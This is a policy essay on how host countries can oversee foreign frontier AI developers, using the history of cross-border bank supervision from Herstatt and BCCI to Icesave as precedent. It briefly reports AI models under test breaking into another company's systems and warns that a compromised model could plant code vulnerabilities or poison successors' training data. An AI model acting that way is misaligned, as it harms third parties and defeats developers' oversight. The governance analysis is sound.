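# National oversight of AI developers whose key decisions are made abroad

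## How a country comes to depend on AI decisions made elsewhere

The most capable AI models are general-purpose. A single model can write software, answer medical questions, translate a contract or operate a computer for a user. A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train these models, and people in almost every country use them. This makes oversight difficult for most governments, which answer to their citizens for safe hospitals, honest banks and working power grids, while the people who decide how the models behave inside those institutions work for foreign companies under foreign law. Bank supervisors, aviation authorities and data-protection regulators have faced versions of this oversight problem before.

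Dependence grows through ordinary purchases, usually without any ministry deciding on it. A bank subscribes to a model for its call centre, a software firm builds a booking system on another, and a clinic buys the booking system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that over half the population uses AI in some countries, though probably less than 10 per cent does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of places with no leading developer of their own, and describes such a state as governing companies "it cannot license or tax". This is a slight overstatement, since a government can tax local sales and ban a product outright, but it has no say in how the model is made.

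### Home and host, branch and subsidiary

The clearest terms come from banking. A firm's *home country* is where its managers run it and make the main decisions. A *host country* is one whose people or businesses the firm serves from abroad. A country can be both. The United States is home to OpenAI and host to the Chinese company Moonshot AI, whose models American firms can download. Writers on AI have coined other pairs of terms. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, use developer states and deployer states, while Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, prefer producer states and dependent states. The bleaker word "dependent" reflects their argument that a producer state can withdraw access in days, even from allies. They were writing after a US export order in June 2026 had led Anthropic to switch off two models for every user worldwide.

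A *frontier developer* is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. A *supervisor* is a public body that continuously monitors particular firms and can demand information and changes from them, as a banking authority does. Courts and prosecutors mostly act only after harm has occurred.

A foreign firm's local legal form determines whom a host government can reach. A *branch* is a foreign office that is legally part of the parent company, so a claim against it is a claim against the parent. A *subsidiary* is a separate local company that the parent owns, with its own assets and directors. A local court can seize the subsidiary's assets but often not the parent's. An AI developer may have neither, since its model can run in a data centre anywhere and reach customers over the internet. If the developer has published the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work),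 anyone with enough computing power can run a copy without further contact with the company.

The big American developers have subsidiaries in Europe. Anthropic names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the provider of its models in the European Economic Area. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI, while an American company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with California's law on frontier AI. The Irish company's directors oversee the handling of the most serious risks for EU purposes, and OpenAI presents material changes to the framework to them. The framework describes no power for those directors to stop a training run. It is useful for European officials to have a company they can contact and penalise, but the engineers and executives who make the key decisions mostly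 work elsewhere.

### Where the developers are

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, Google in Mountain View and Meta in Menlo Park, all in California. Moonshot AI is based in Beijing, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in Hangzhou. The research group Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. Woodward and Rogoyski judge that the gap has narrowed significantly in the past year. They also estimate that the two countries account for about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems. The cost of staying at the leading edge grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold each year. Given this concentration and rising cost, few governments can afford to develop their own frontier systems instead of hosting foreign developers.

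Some countries are borderline cases. France has Mistral AI and Canada has Cohere, and both companies train general-purpose models. Schwab and colleagues still class both countries as lacking a frontier developer because, by outside estimates, neither company has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), the threshold in California's law.

Google DeepMind is harder to classify. It began in London in 2010, Google bought it in 2014, and in 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its own AI research group. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, runs it from London, and its researchers there and in California build Gemini, Google's main family of models. Alphabet, Google's Californian parent company, owns and funds the laboratory, and Google sells the results. British officials can visit the premises, apply British law to the staff and ask Hassabis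 to appear before Parliament. But they cannot instruct Alphabet's board, and an American export order to Alphabet could cut off Gemini in Britain as it could in Brazil. Britain is at least partly a home country if the laboratory counts as the developer, but a host with unusually good access if the owner does.

### Five decisions

Training comes first and determines much of what follows. Schwab and colleagues note that a model's dangerous abilities arise during training, and every product built on the model inherits them. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, one member of staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves the relevant development and deployment decisions, and the board approves changes to the policy. An appendix sets out when Anthropic would delay development, based on facts about its rivals, such as whether it has a clear lead over them or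 whether they have all adopted strong safety measures. These conditions do not refer to foreign governments, and a host authority will not ordinarily know that a training run has begun.

Next the company's own staff start to use the model. *Internal deployment* means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before releasing it or without ever doing so. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Anthropic opened an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to staff on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it told the public on 7 April. It was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour review of its behaviour before giving staff access, which it had never done before. The public announcement came in a system card, the technical report that accompanies a model, which also described problematic actions by early internal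 versions. Outsiders learned about the internal use only afterwards, and only because Anthropic chose to disclose it.

A host government has reason to care about a model that none of its citizens can use. Developers use these models to build the next ones, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) warns that a compromised model could plant vulnerabilities in code or poison the training data of its successors, which customers abroad will later use. Internal models can also do damage directly: in July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Developers may also come to do more of their work with unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies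 hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." If the companies do keep these models internal, host authorities will know least about the strongest ones.

Legal duties to disclose internal use are limited even in developers' home countries. California requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and the EU code asks for a description of how a developer has used the model. Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what information about internal deployments a developer should disclose or make public. OpenAI applies its own risk process to internal models only "in some cases".

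Release is the decision that host countries notice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and company leaders, overseen by a board committee, approve or reject its advice. Governments take part only as testers, if at all. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several outside groups, including government organisations, and used their results in its assessment. It found the model so good at discovering and exploiting unknown software flaws that the company released it only to a small number of partners, for defensive work. Many host governments would have approved of this restriction, but Anthropic stated that its scaling policy had not required it, so Anthropic could also have chosen a general release. Either way, a government without a testing arrangement would have read about the decision in the system card.

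Safeguards against harmful use of a capable model include training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, limiting who can have an account, and watching for abuse. A host government has some real power over safeguards because local businesses that build on the model do part of this work. Hacker and colleagues argue that a regulator can police these businesses more easily than a few giant foreign firms, because they are numerous, compete with one another and are within reach of local courts. I expect this to hold for a bank's chatbot or a clinic's triage tool.

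Hacker and colleagues concede that deployers cannot mitigate every risk. Schwab and colleagues give the example of whether a model can generate sexual images of children, which depends on its training data and safety tuning. The developer chooses both for every country the model reaches. Developers can also change the safeguards on a model already in use. When Anthropic restored foreign access to one of its withdrawn models on 1 July 2026, the model had tighter safeguards than before.

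The last decision is whom to tell when something goes wrong. The developer often knows first. OpenAI's staff investigate, and the company then decides for itself whether any law requires it to report and whether to contact anyone voluntarily. Its definition of systemic risk, like the one Anthropic uses for regulatory purposes, treats more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage from a single incident as severe harm. An attack could close a small country's tax office for a month and fall well short of that threshold, though reporting laws can set lower ones.

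Host governments have started to write their own rules, but so far these are weak on the most important points. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions are in binding law. The EU has powers over foreign developers, but no other jurisdiction in the sample legally requires developers to evaluate their models. Almost all public bodies that test models lack the power to act on what they find. Incident reports mostly go through older channels. A bank reports to the banking regulator and a hospital to the health ministry, while the company that built the model may not have to report to the country at all.

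### An invented release

Suppose a company in San Francisco makes a model called Larch and sells it in a country of twelve million people. The country is outside the EU and has no testing agreement and no AI law. The company's subsidiary in the capital has a sales team and one lawyer.

The company starts training Larch on 12 January, and nobody tells the host country's authorities, then or later. On 2 March the company's staff begin using an early version for their own programming. The host learns of this six weeks later, on 13 April, from one sentence in the system card. In the meantime, testers from the home government have found that Larch can break into an old file-sharing program, and the company has added a filter to block such requests. The card refers to the program as "legacy enterprise software". Forty hospitals in the host country run it, but their technicians can't know that the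 phrase refers to their program.

The company releases Larch on 13 April. By evening Larch is answering patients' questions in the host country, because a local booking service always uses the newest version. The health ministry did not approve the change and does not know about it. On 6 May the company loosens the filter, which had been refusing too many legitimate customers. It does not announce this, and the host country never finds out.

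On 19 May criminals in a third country use Larch to get into the hospitals' file-sharing program and lock the patient records. The hospitals report the attack to the host's national cyber agency within hours, but the host does not know that the criminals used Larch. The company's monitoring team spots the accounts on 21 May and closes them. Its lawyers check which laws require a report and send one to an authority in California, which has no instruction to pass it abroad. On 9 June the company publishes a review of recent misuse that describes an attack on "a hospital group". An official at the cyber agency recognises the details, nineteen days after the company found the accounts.

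The agency writes to the subsidiary and asks for the account records and the history of the filter. The subsidiary holds neither, so its lawyer forwards the letter to San Francisco. The host country could fine the subsidiary or ban Larch, but a ban would disconnect the booking service without affecting the criminals, who were never customers in the host country.

The host country's officials would want to know whether their own ministry, the subsidiary, or the government where the company built Larch was responsible for checking it before it reached their hospitals. They would also want to know who must be told about a dangerous finding or an attack, and how soon, since California had a report that they lacked. Finally, they would want a list of what nobody covers, including the 6 May change to the filter, which no authority in either country was responsible for reviewing.

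## 1974 to 1996: Bank supervisors divide responsibility, and the BCCI collapse

Bank supervisors began to divide responsibility for foreign firms after several banks failed in 1974. On 26 June that year the West German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a private bank in Cologne that had lost heavily by betting on exchange rates. The banking day had ended in Germany, but it was still morning in New York. Banks abroad had already paid Herstatt in marks and never received the dollars they were owed in return. German officials had closed the bank under German law, but foreign banks bore much of the cost.

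In October Franklin National Bank of New York, which had a large branch in London, failed too. George Blunden's *International co-operation in banking supervision* (1977) explained why supervisors could no longer treat such failures as local. Weakness in one bank spreads faster when banks are more closely connected, and by the 1970s banks were connected across borders.

At the end of 1974 the central bank governors of the Group of Ten, the main industrial economies, set up a committee of bank supervisors, now called the Basel Committee. It has met in Basel, Switzerland, since February 1975. It cannot order a bank or a government to do anything. Its members are national officials who agree on how they will supervise banks, then try to get their own countries' laws changed where those laws conflict with what they agreed.

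### The 1975 Concordat

In September 1975 the Committee sent the governors a short report on banks' foreign offices, soon known as the Concordat. The Committee kept it confidential until March 1981. The full text is in Ente Luigi Einaudi's *International Banking* (1981), a set of papers from a conference in Perugia. The members' basic aim was to ensure that no foreign banking office escaped supervision. They admitted that they could not draw up clear-cut rules for every situation, so they settled for guidelines that varied with the type of risk and the legal form of the office.

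A bank is illiquid if it cannot find the cash to pay what it owes today, even if its loans are good. It is insolvent if it owes more than it owns. Liquidity depends on local money markets and rules, and only a local authority can check it from day to day, so the Committee made it mainly the host's job. Responsibility for solvency depended more on the legal form of the foreign office. A branch can only be as solvent as its parent, so the Committee left its solvency to the home authority. The host had primary responsibility for a subsidiary's solvency, but the home authority was supposed to bear in mind that the parent might feel morally bound to rescue it.

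The Committee also wanted supervisors to exchange reports and inspect the foreign offices of the banks they supervised. Its members knew that bank secrecy laws often made this impossible.

Even where everyone followed the guidelines, each supervisor saw only part of the bank. Suppose a parent bank has $100 million of shareholders' capital and $1,000 million of assets, including a $50 million stake in a foreign subsidiary. The subsidiary counts this $50 million as its own capital and makes $500 million of loans. The home and host supervisors each see a bank whose capital is a tenth of its assets. But the group has only $100 million of capital to absorb losses on $1,450 million of loans, which is less than 7 per cent.

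The remedy is *consolidated supervision*, in which one supervisor examines the whole group worldwide. In June 1979 the president of the Bank for International Settlements, writing for the governors, asked the supervisors of the Group of Ten and Switzerland to introduce it. Two years later the European Commission reported, in a note also among the Perugia papers, that Ireland, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom already made extensive use of it. Germany and Greece had no provision for it, and neither did Italy and Luxembourg, where the next big failure occurred.

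### Banco Ambrosiano and the 1983 revision

Banco Ambrosiano of Milan was Italy's second-largest private bank. It collapsed in 1982 when it could not collect about $1.3 billion it had lent to foreign shell companies with ties to the Vatican's bank, according to Loterre's *Banco Ambrosiano*, an entry in a French reference database. The Italian authorities started emergency lending to the Milan bank on 7 July, and seven Italian banks then formed a new group to take over its business, but not its overseas subsidiaries. British, Swiss and West German banks were waiting that August to learn whether an Ambrosiano company in Luxembourg, which was in default on up to $500 million, would repay them, according to the newspaper report *New bank plan*.

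The Italian authorities did not consider themselves responsible for this Luxembourg company's debts. Luxembourg's banking supervisors had not supervised it because it counted there as a holding company (a company that exists to own others), not a bank. The Committee had noticed in 1975 that one country might class an office as a bank when another did not, but it had not settled who should then supervise the office. The 120 creditor banks eventually reached a settlement in which the Vatican agreed to pay $244 million. Time's *A Moral Duty* reported that the Vatican insisted on a clause stating that it was paying for moral reasons only.

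The Committee took less than a year to revise the Concordat. Basel Committee's *Principles for the Supervision of Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) differs from the earlier text mainly on the solvency of subsidiaries:

| | 1975 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Solvency of a branch | Home | Home, with a general duty on the host to monitor |
| Solvency of a subsidiary | Mainly host | Host and home jointly |
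| Liquidity of a branch | Mainly host | Mainly host; home watches the whole group |
| Liquidity of a subsidiary | Mainly host | Mainly host; home watches the whole group |

The Committee gave two reasons for involving the home authority. Nobody can judge whether a parent is solvent without looking at all its foreign offices, and a parent cannot in practice be indifferent when a subsidiary is in trouble. It added that consolidated supervision did not reduce the host's own duties. The Japanese scholar Watanabe describes the change as a move from separate supervision led by the host to shared and overlapping responsibility led by the home country.

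Under the revised text, a home authority that thinks the host's supervision is weak should extend its own supervision as far as it can, or discourage its bank from staying there. If the host thinks home supervision is weak or absent, it should discourage the bank from operating, forbid it if the law allows, or impose conditions. Each should tell the other immediately about serious problems. In a provision that closely fits the Ambrosiano case, the home authority should make sure that somebody adequately supervises any holding companies in the middle of a bank's group, or else not let the bank have them.

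All of this was advice on good practice, and the Committee said that members' laws did not necessarily allow it. The advice also did not cover whether any central bank would lend to a foreign office in a crisis, which was the question that mattered most to Ambrosiano's creditors.

Two months earlier, the Basel Committee's *Authorisation Procedures for Banks' Foreign Establishments* (1983) had addressed banks that are registered in one country but do most or all of their business elsewhere. It said there might be no great problem if the country of registration supervised the bank worldwide, or at least received regular information. Otherwise, it said, the host country should refuse a licence or attach strict conditions, for example on capital or on the independence of the local managers. BCCI, a bank of this kind, had been operating from the centre of London for more than a decade.

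### A bank with no home supervisor

Agha Hasan Abedi, a Pakistani banker, founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) and opened its first London branch in 1972. A holding company in Luxembourg owned the group's two main banks, one registered in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Neither did much business where it was registered. Anthony Nelson, a Treasury minister, told the House of Commons that the Luxembourg bank had 47 branches in 13 countries, including Britain, the Cayman bank had 63 branches in 28 countries, and other companies in the group had 255 more offices (Hansard, 1992). Abedi and his senior staff ran all of them from London.

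*The Regulators*, a chapter of the 1992 report on BCCI by US senators John Kerry and Hank Brown, describes how each authority left supervision of the bank to others. Luxembourg's supervisors said 98 per cent of the group's activities were outside their jurisdiction. The Cayman authorities did not supervise the banks they licensed. The Bank of England considered BCCI a foreign bank and therefore the responsibility of Luxembourg and the Caymans. One firm audited the Luxembourg side and another the Cayman side, so for years no auditor saw the whole group.

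An official in a host country could see the danger from BCCI's structure alone, without proof of fraud. In the mid-1970s, a young man with little money of his own applied to buy a New York bank with BCCI's backing. John Heimann, New York State's chief banking regulator, found that BCCI had no central regulator, two auditors and no consolidated accounts. He concluded that nobody could know its true financial position and stopped the application.

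BCCI then secretly bought American banks through front men. In 1981 the Federal Reserve approved the takeover of a Washington banking group, later called First American, after the buyers and their lawyers assured it that BCCI was neither financing nor directing the purchase. The assurance was false. The Federal Reserve also saw little of BCCI's own American branches, because individual states had licensed them.

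The Bank of England was uneasy about BCCI from early on, and in 1978 stopped it from opening more British offices, after their number had grown from four in 1973 to 45 in 1977. In 1980 the Bank refused BCCI full recognition as a bank but gave it a licence to take deposits. Sir Thomas Bingham, the judge who later investigated the supervision of BCCI for the British government, criticised this decision. An MP read out his view in the Commons debate that if a group's structure stopped the Bank from finding out how it did business, the Bank was "not only entitled but obliged to refuse a licence". Nelson answered that in 1979 BCCI was profitable, its auditors had not qualified their reports and nobody had concrete evidence of wrongdoing. This does not answer Bingham's point, which was about what the Bank was unable to see.

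The Bank of England had two later chances to take charge. In 1982 it tried to get BCCI to set up a British company that it could supervise. Abedi angrily refused, and the Bank gave up. In 1985 Luxembourg's supervisors, who knew they could not do the job, asked the Bank to require such a company and become the lead supervisor. This time the Bank discouraged the idea. Brian Quinn, one of its executive directors, later explained the decision to MPs: "You become lead regulator of an organisation you believe you can regulate."

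In December 1985 Bank of England examiners spent a week in BCCI's London offices, apparently for the first time. One of them wrote in an internal memorandum that BCCI's real head office was on six floors of 100 Leadenhall Street, and that the Bank of England was already in effect its main supervisor. He suggested letting BCCI incorporate in Britain if it moved its central staff out of London. By then the Bank had also learned of trading losses that had nearly wiped out BCCI's capital. The trading department moved to Abu Dhabi, whose ruling family had close ties to BCCI. *The Regulators* treats the move as one the Bank failed to prevent, while Nelson told the Commons that the Bank had insisted on it as a safeguard. Either way, the move took records that had been within walking distance of British supervisors to another country.

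Luxembourg's fallback was a *supervisory college*, a standing group of the authorities that oversee one firm. It based the proposal on the 1983 Concordat, although that text does not mention colleges and only calls for authorities to coordinate when a holding company owns banks in several countries. Supervisors from eight countries formed the college in 1987, but it did not meet until April 1988. The members discussed BCCI's enormous loans to a few customers, including the supposed owners of First American. Bingham found that they did not examine the loans in detail or ask for a timetable for reducing them. They also talked about inviting Hong Kong, the Caymans and perhaps the United States, whose supervisors would have recognised the First American loans at once. Swaleh Naqvi, who was about to succeed Abedi as head of the bank, objected that a college that large would be unmanageable.

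A year later Price Waterhouse, by then BCCI's only auditor, told the college that some of the bank's largest borrowers were paying neither interest nor principal. Neither the Bank of England nor Luxembourg's supervisors proposed any particular action, and Price Waterhouse signed the accounts. The college had given the supervisors a shared view of BCCI, but each still had a reason to think that another should act next.

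### What the Bank of England knew, and when

In October 1989 a senior BCCI officer secretly began to tell Price Waterhouse about dummy loans and false accounts in the Cayman Islands. Early in 1990 two men from the firm went to see Roger Barnes, head of banking supervision at the Bank of England. They entered the building separately in case someone from BCCI recognised them, and all three agreed to keep no record of the meeting. Blackhurst reports in *'Deep Throat' started rout of BCCI* that Barnes later remembered them complaining only about a difficult audit. Bingham thought they had probably told him about the informant and some of the suspect transactions.

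They returned on 2 March and talked at greater length about whether Naqvi could be trusted, this time with someone taking notes. Barnes did not tell the Board of Banking Supervision, the panel of outside experts who advised the Bank, because he had heard only suspicions. Bingham called this a misjudgement. His reasoning, printed in The Independent's *Bingham Report on BCCI*, was that an auditor with a good reputation does not voice such doubts about a client without fairly substantial grounds.

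On 18 April 1990 Price Waterhouse reported in writing that some of BCCI's transactions were "false and deceitful", and that nobody could yet say how far the fraud went. BCCI needed at least $1.8 billion to survive. The Bank of England could have closed it, but instead agreed to a rescue in which Abu Dhabi put in $1.2 billion and guaranteed BCCI's losses. Price Waterhouse signed the accounts for another year. BCCI's head office, senior officers and records moved from London to Abu Dhabi with the Bank's agreement. Nobody told the depositors. Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the governor of the Bank of England, later told MPs that he had seen evidence of individual frauds but not of fraud throughout BCCI. He said "we would have rather fewer banks than we do at the moment" if the Bank closed every bank where it found a fraud or two.

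In the same month, the Basel Committee issued a supplement to the Concordat on sharing information between supervisors. The Bank of England was not following the supplement's spirit. That spring, the Federal Reserve asked the Bank about BCCI's lending against First American's shares, and the Bank withheld important information because it feared disrupting the rescue. Kerry and Brown estimate that this delayed a full American investigation by about eight months.

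The Federal Reserve found out from Robert Morgenthau, the Manhattan district attorney, who was conducting a criminal investigation of BCCI and had obtained some of the audit reports after months of effort. The Federal Reserve opened a formal investigation on 3 January 1991. In March the Bank of England commissioned a formal report from Price Waterhouse under section 41 of the Banking Act, and the draft arrived on 22 June. It described fraud on a significant scale, involving many people inside and outside the bank. Morgenthau was by then a few weeks from indicting BCCI, which would have caused a run on the bank anyway. On 5 July 1991 supervisors shut BCCI internationally, in an action the Bank of England started without effectively warning BCCI's Abu Dhabi owners.

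Kerry and Brown wrote that the Bank had inadvertently become a partner in a cover-up. Bingham found no conspiracy, cover-up or bad faith, according to the Chancellor's summary of his report in Hansard (1992), but he did find that the Bank had relied on Luxembourg for too long and had not followed up its leads. He had much better access than the senators, since he saw the government's and the Bank's papers and took evidence from more than 200 witnesses. However, he heard them in private, and the government did not publish the appendices. His description of the last phase as a "tragedy of errors, misunderstandings and failures of communication" seems more plausible than a plot. The errors still harmed people who opened BCCI accounts in the fifteen months after April 1990.

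Bingham accepted that closing BCCI was an appropriate choice. He noted that the Bank of England had a statutory duty to protect depositors in the United Kingdom, and that a worldwide closure on that ground alone might look "unacceptably chauvinistic". He was reassured that many other supervisors had agreed with the closure. Even so, the Bank's decision under British law took away the savings of people in dozens of countries, and most of their governments had no part in it.

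### The losses

BCCI had about $16 billion on its books when it closed. The Financial Transparency Coalition, a campaign group, puts the damage at $11 billion for 1.4 million depositors in *TJN's Prem Sikka has blasted open the BCCI case*. The eventual loss was smaller because the liquidators recovered much more than first expected. In November 1992, Nelson expected creditors to get back 30 to 40 per cent, and the liquidators had not yet paid them anything.

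The British branches held £1.85 billion, of which only £240 million belonged to people living in the United Kingdom. Several local councils had also deposited public money there. Britain's deposit protection scheme had paid out £54 million by late 1992, and the government refused to add to it. Ministers argued that the fraudsters were responsible for the losses, and that full compensation would encourage people to put their money in reckless banks.

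Some of the depositors, led by Three Rivers District Council, sued the Bank of England over its supervision of BCCI. British law protected the Bank from ordinary negligence claims, so they had to show that its officials had acted in bad faith. Although Bingham had severely criticised the Bank's supervision, the claimants abandoned the case in 2005 after more than a decade of litigation, and the Bank owed the depositors no compensation.

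### New rules, 1991 to 1995

The United States acted first, with the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act of 1991. The act barred a foreign bank from entering the country unless its home authority supervised it on a consolidated basis and it agreed to give American supervisors the information they wanted. The Federal Reserve gained the power to examine any American office of a foreign bank, and federal regulators could shut down the American business of a foreign bank that behaved unlawfully or unsafely. The act put Heimann's reasoning into law. Kerry and Brown still saw a gap, because a bank could qualify even if its home supervisor was very lax. They also warned that American supervisors could get information from banks that did business in the United States, but not from a bank in a secrecy haven that merely received BCCI's money.

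In July 1992 the Basel Committee followed with Basel Committee's *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992). Members of the Committee had previously recommended good practice to each other. They now expected each other to observe four standards:

1. A home authority that is capable of consolidated supervision should supervise every international bank and banking group.
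2. A bank should have the consent of both its home authority and the host authority before it opens an office abroad.
3. Home authorities should have the right to gather information from their banks' foreign offices.
4. A host that finds any of these standards unmet may restrict the bank or keep it out.

According to the Committee, a capable home authority receives information on the group's worldwide business and checks it, through inspections or other means. It can forbid company structures that get in the way of supervision, and it can stop a bank from opening in particular countries. The host decides whether the home authority meets this test by looking at its legal powers and past conduct. A host may still admit a bank whose home authority fails the test, but only if the host takes on adequate supervision of the local offices by itself. A host country that wanted to apply the same test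 to a frontier developer would first have to find an authority that examines the company worldwide.

The second standard also covers disputes like the one between Luxembourg and London. If a bank's managers are somewhere unexpected, either authority can open talks about who should take primary responsibility, and an authority that does nothing has accepted the usual division. This would have stopped the Bank of England from ignoring the question, but it would not have forced the Bank to accept primary responsibility in 1985. Under the fourth standard, though, other countries could have refused to admit BCCI until an authority took primary responsibility for it.

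Bingham thought the most important lesson of BCCI was that governments should outlaw banking groups whose structure hides their business from supervisors. European banking law already included a non-binding recital that a bank should have its head office in the country where it is registered, and Bingham proposed making this an express requirement. The European Union did so in June 1995, in what lawyers often call the post-BCCI directive. An EU bank can no longer register in Luxembourg while its managers run it from London or Abu Dhabi. The rule does not cover AI developers, and it cannot help a host country outside the EU with a bank registered in the Caymans.

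### What still went wrong

The American law professor Duncan Alford argued in *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992) that the standards did not significantly improve international regulation, that countries would have difficulty putting them into practice, and that banks could still slip through gaps in supervision. One gap was in information sharing. The Committee had considered a minimum standard for it but decided that it could not write one, so supervisors would go on deciding case by case what to share, and promised only their best efforts. Under the standards, host supervisors were also to give credit to a home authority that was "actively working" towards meeting them, with no deadline.

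A case in 1995 showed that the worry about information was justified. A bond trader at the New York branch of Daiwa, a large Japanese bank, confessed to his employers that he had hidden about $1.1 billion of losses. Daiwa told officials at Japan's Ministry of Finance in early August, but did not tell the Federal Reserve until the middle of September. The ministry, which was Daiwa's home supervisor, had known for weeks and had not told the Federal Reserve. In November, American regulators ordered Daiwa to end its business in the United States, an effective response that supervisors in the BCCI era had lacked.

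By then a working group of the Basel Committee and the supervisors of offshore financial centres was studying why the standards were hard to apply. Supervisors from 140 countries endorsed its report, *The Supervision of Cross-Border Banking* (Basel Committee, 1996), which contains 29 recommendations. Bank secrecy was the most familiar obstacle. In a few countries a host supervisor could not give a depositor's name to a foreign supervisor under any circumstances. Some countries also did not let a home supervisor inspect its banks' offices there. The working group wanted these countries to change their laws, and in the meantime suggested ways round them. For example, the host supervisor or an outside auditor could inspect the office under the home supervisor's direction.

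Hosts also had reasons to be careful. In many countries, a court can force a supervisor to hand over information it received in confidence from abroad. The members could not agree on what a home supervisor should do if it found evidence of a serious crime during a foreign inspection. Some thought it should need the host's approval before telling its own police, but under the main recommendation it is only asked to inform the host. Both issues matter because a host will share less information if it expects that information to end up in a foreign court.

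The working group also listed kinds of bank that could still escape supervision. A *shell branch* is licensed in one country but run by managers in another, so it may have no real supervision in either. Two banks in different countries may also have the same owners without either owning the other. Nobody then supervises them as one group, and the owners can move money between them when trouble comes.

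The most basic difficulty was that hosts had no agreed way to tell whether a home authority was doing its job. The Committee had surveyed supervisors in 1993 and 1994, but their answers were subjective and nobody had checked them. The working group wrote a checklist that includes whether the home authority can verify a bank's figures and has a record of acting when problems arise. It warned that two hosts might use the checklist on the same country and reach different conclusions, because a host with few staff needs more from the home authority. Its members did not want rating agencies or accounting firms to make the assessments. The Committee refused to let its own secretariat make even fact-finding visits to offshore centres, because people would take the visits for a seal of approval.

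In 1997 the Committee published 25 core principles for bank supervision in general. Alford's much later paper, *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision*, traces how voluntary cooperation became binding law in the EU over about fifty years, in response to a series of failures and crises. Binding rules on colleges came only after 2008.

Under the 1996 report, a home supervisor that suspects a problem in a local office must tell the host supervisor immediately. If the whole group is deteriorating, the home supervisor should only "endeavour" to keep hosts informed, and decide case by case, because the subject is so sensitive.

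## 2008 to 2023: Icesave, Lehman and the return of host-country control

European law made the Basel Concordat's advisory division of responsibility binding and removed most of a host country's right to refuse a foreign bank. From 1993 a bank licensed in one EU member state could open branches in any other, a right known as the *passport*. A year later the right was extended to Iceland and Norway, which had joined the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). The bank notified its home supervisor, which passed the notice to the host. The home supervisor remained responsible for the whole bank's solvency, and the home country's deposit insurance covered customers at every branch. The host could check whether a branch had enough cash to meet withdrawals, but could do little else. The Basel standards of 1992 allowed a host to keep out a bank whose home supervisor it doubted,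 but EEA countries could not do this to each other's banks because European law presumed that every member's supervisor was competent.

Iceland tested that presumption. It had about 320,000 people and three banks, Landsbanki, Kaupthing and Glitnir, which had borrowed heavily abroad and grown to many times the size of the national economy. All three collapsed in the same week of October 2008. Some of their British customers had accounts with a branch and others with a subsidiary, so the two can be compared.

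### Icesave and Edge

Around the start of 2006, rating agencies criticised the Icelandic banks for relying too little on deposits. Landsbanki then sought savers in Britain, where it already owned a small bank called Heritable. In October 2006 it launched an internet savings account called Icesave through its London branch, although it could have taken the deposits through Heritable.

The Icelandic parliament's Special Investigation Commission, in *Deposits in Financial Institutions in Branches Abroad* (2010), traced the choice of a branch over a subsidiary to British rules on large exposures, which limit how much a bank may lend to a single borrower, including its own parent. A subsidiary could have sent little of the money to Iceland, while a branch could send most of it. Staff at Heritable, a British bank, still ran the accounts from day to day, so savers dealt with them but held a claim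 on an Icelandic bank.

Icesave paid some of the best rates in Britain. Its deposits grew from £774.5 million at the end of 2006 to £4.9 billion in January 2008. By the middle of 2007 the London branch owed depositors of all kinds £5.5 billion, while the Central Bank of Iceland had foreign currency worth £1.2 billion. A central bank can lend its own currency freely to a bank that faces a run, but Iceland's could not create pounds. The Commission thought the central bank should have seen the danger by mid-2007, and found no sign that any Icelandic authority had assessed how stable the deposits were.

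Kaupthing also started its internet account, Edge, in its British branch, but soon moved it to a British subsidiary, Kaupthing Singer & Friedlander (KSF), because the British media were asking whether Iceland's deposit guarantee fund could pay. By 30 September 2008, Edge accounts with subsidiaries in Britain and the Isle of Man held €3.6 billion.

### A host with one power

The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's bank supervisor at the time, had power only over the Icesave branch's liquidity. It had waived that power until 2011 and left liquidity supervision to its Icelandic counterpart, the FME. Between 10 February and 22 April 2008, savers who had read bad news about Iceland withdrew close to £1 billion, about a fifth of Icesave's deposits.

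The FSA wanted Landsbanki to move Icesave into Heritable, which would have brought the deposits under British supervision and insurance. According to Sigurjón Árnason, one of Landsbanki's two chief executives, the FSA also wanted a fifth of the whole bank's assets transferred too. The bank called the move urgent on 4 April, but by 24 April, when the run had died down, it called the move a matter for the medium or longer term.

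The FSA had no power to order the move, so it used its power over liquidity. In May it ended the waiver and made the branch keep 5 per cent of its instant-access balances, about £110 million, at the Bank of England. It set no limit on how much of the rest could go to Iceland. In July it asked Landsbanki to cap deposits at £5 billion. Landsbanki refused, then accepted after the FSA threatened to intervene.

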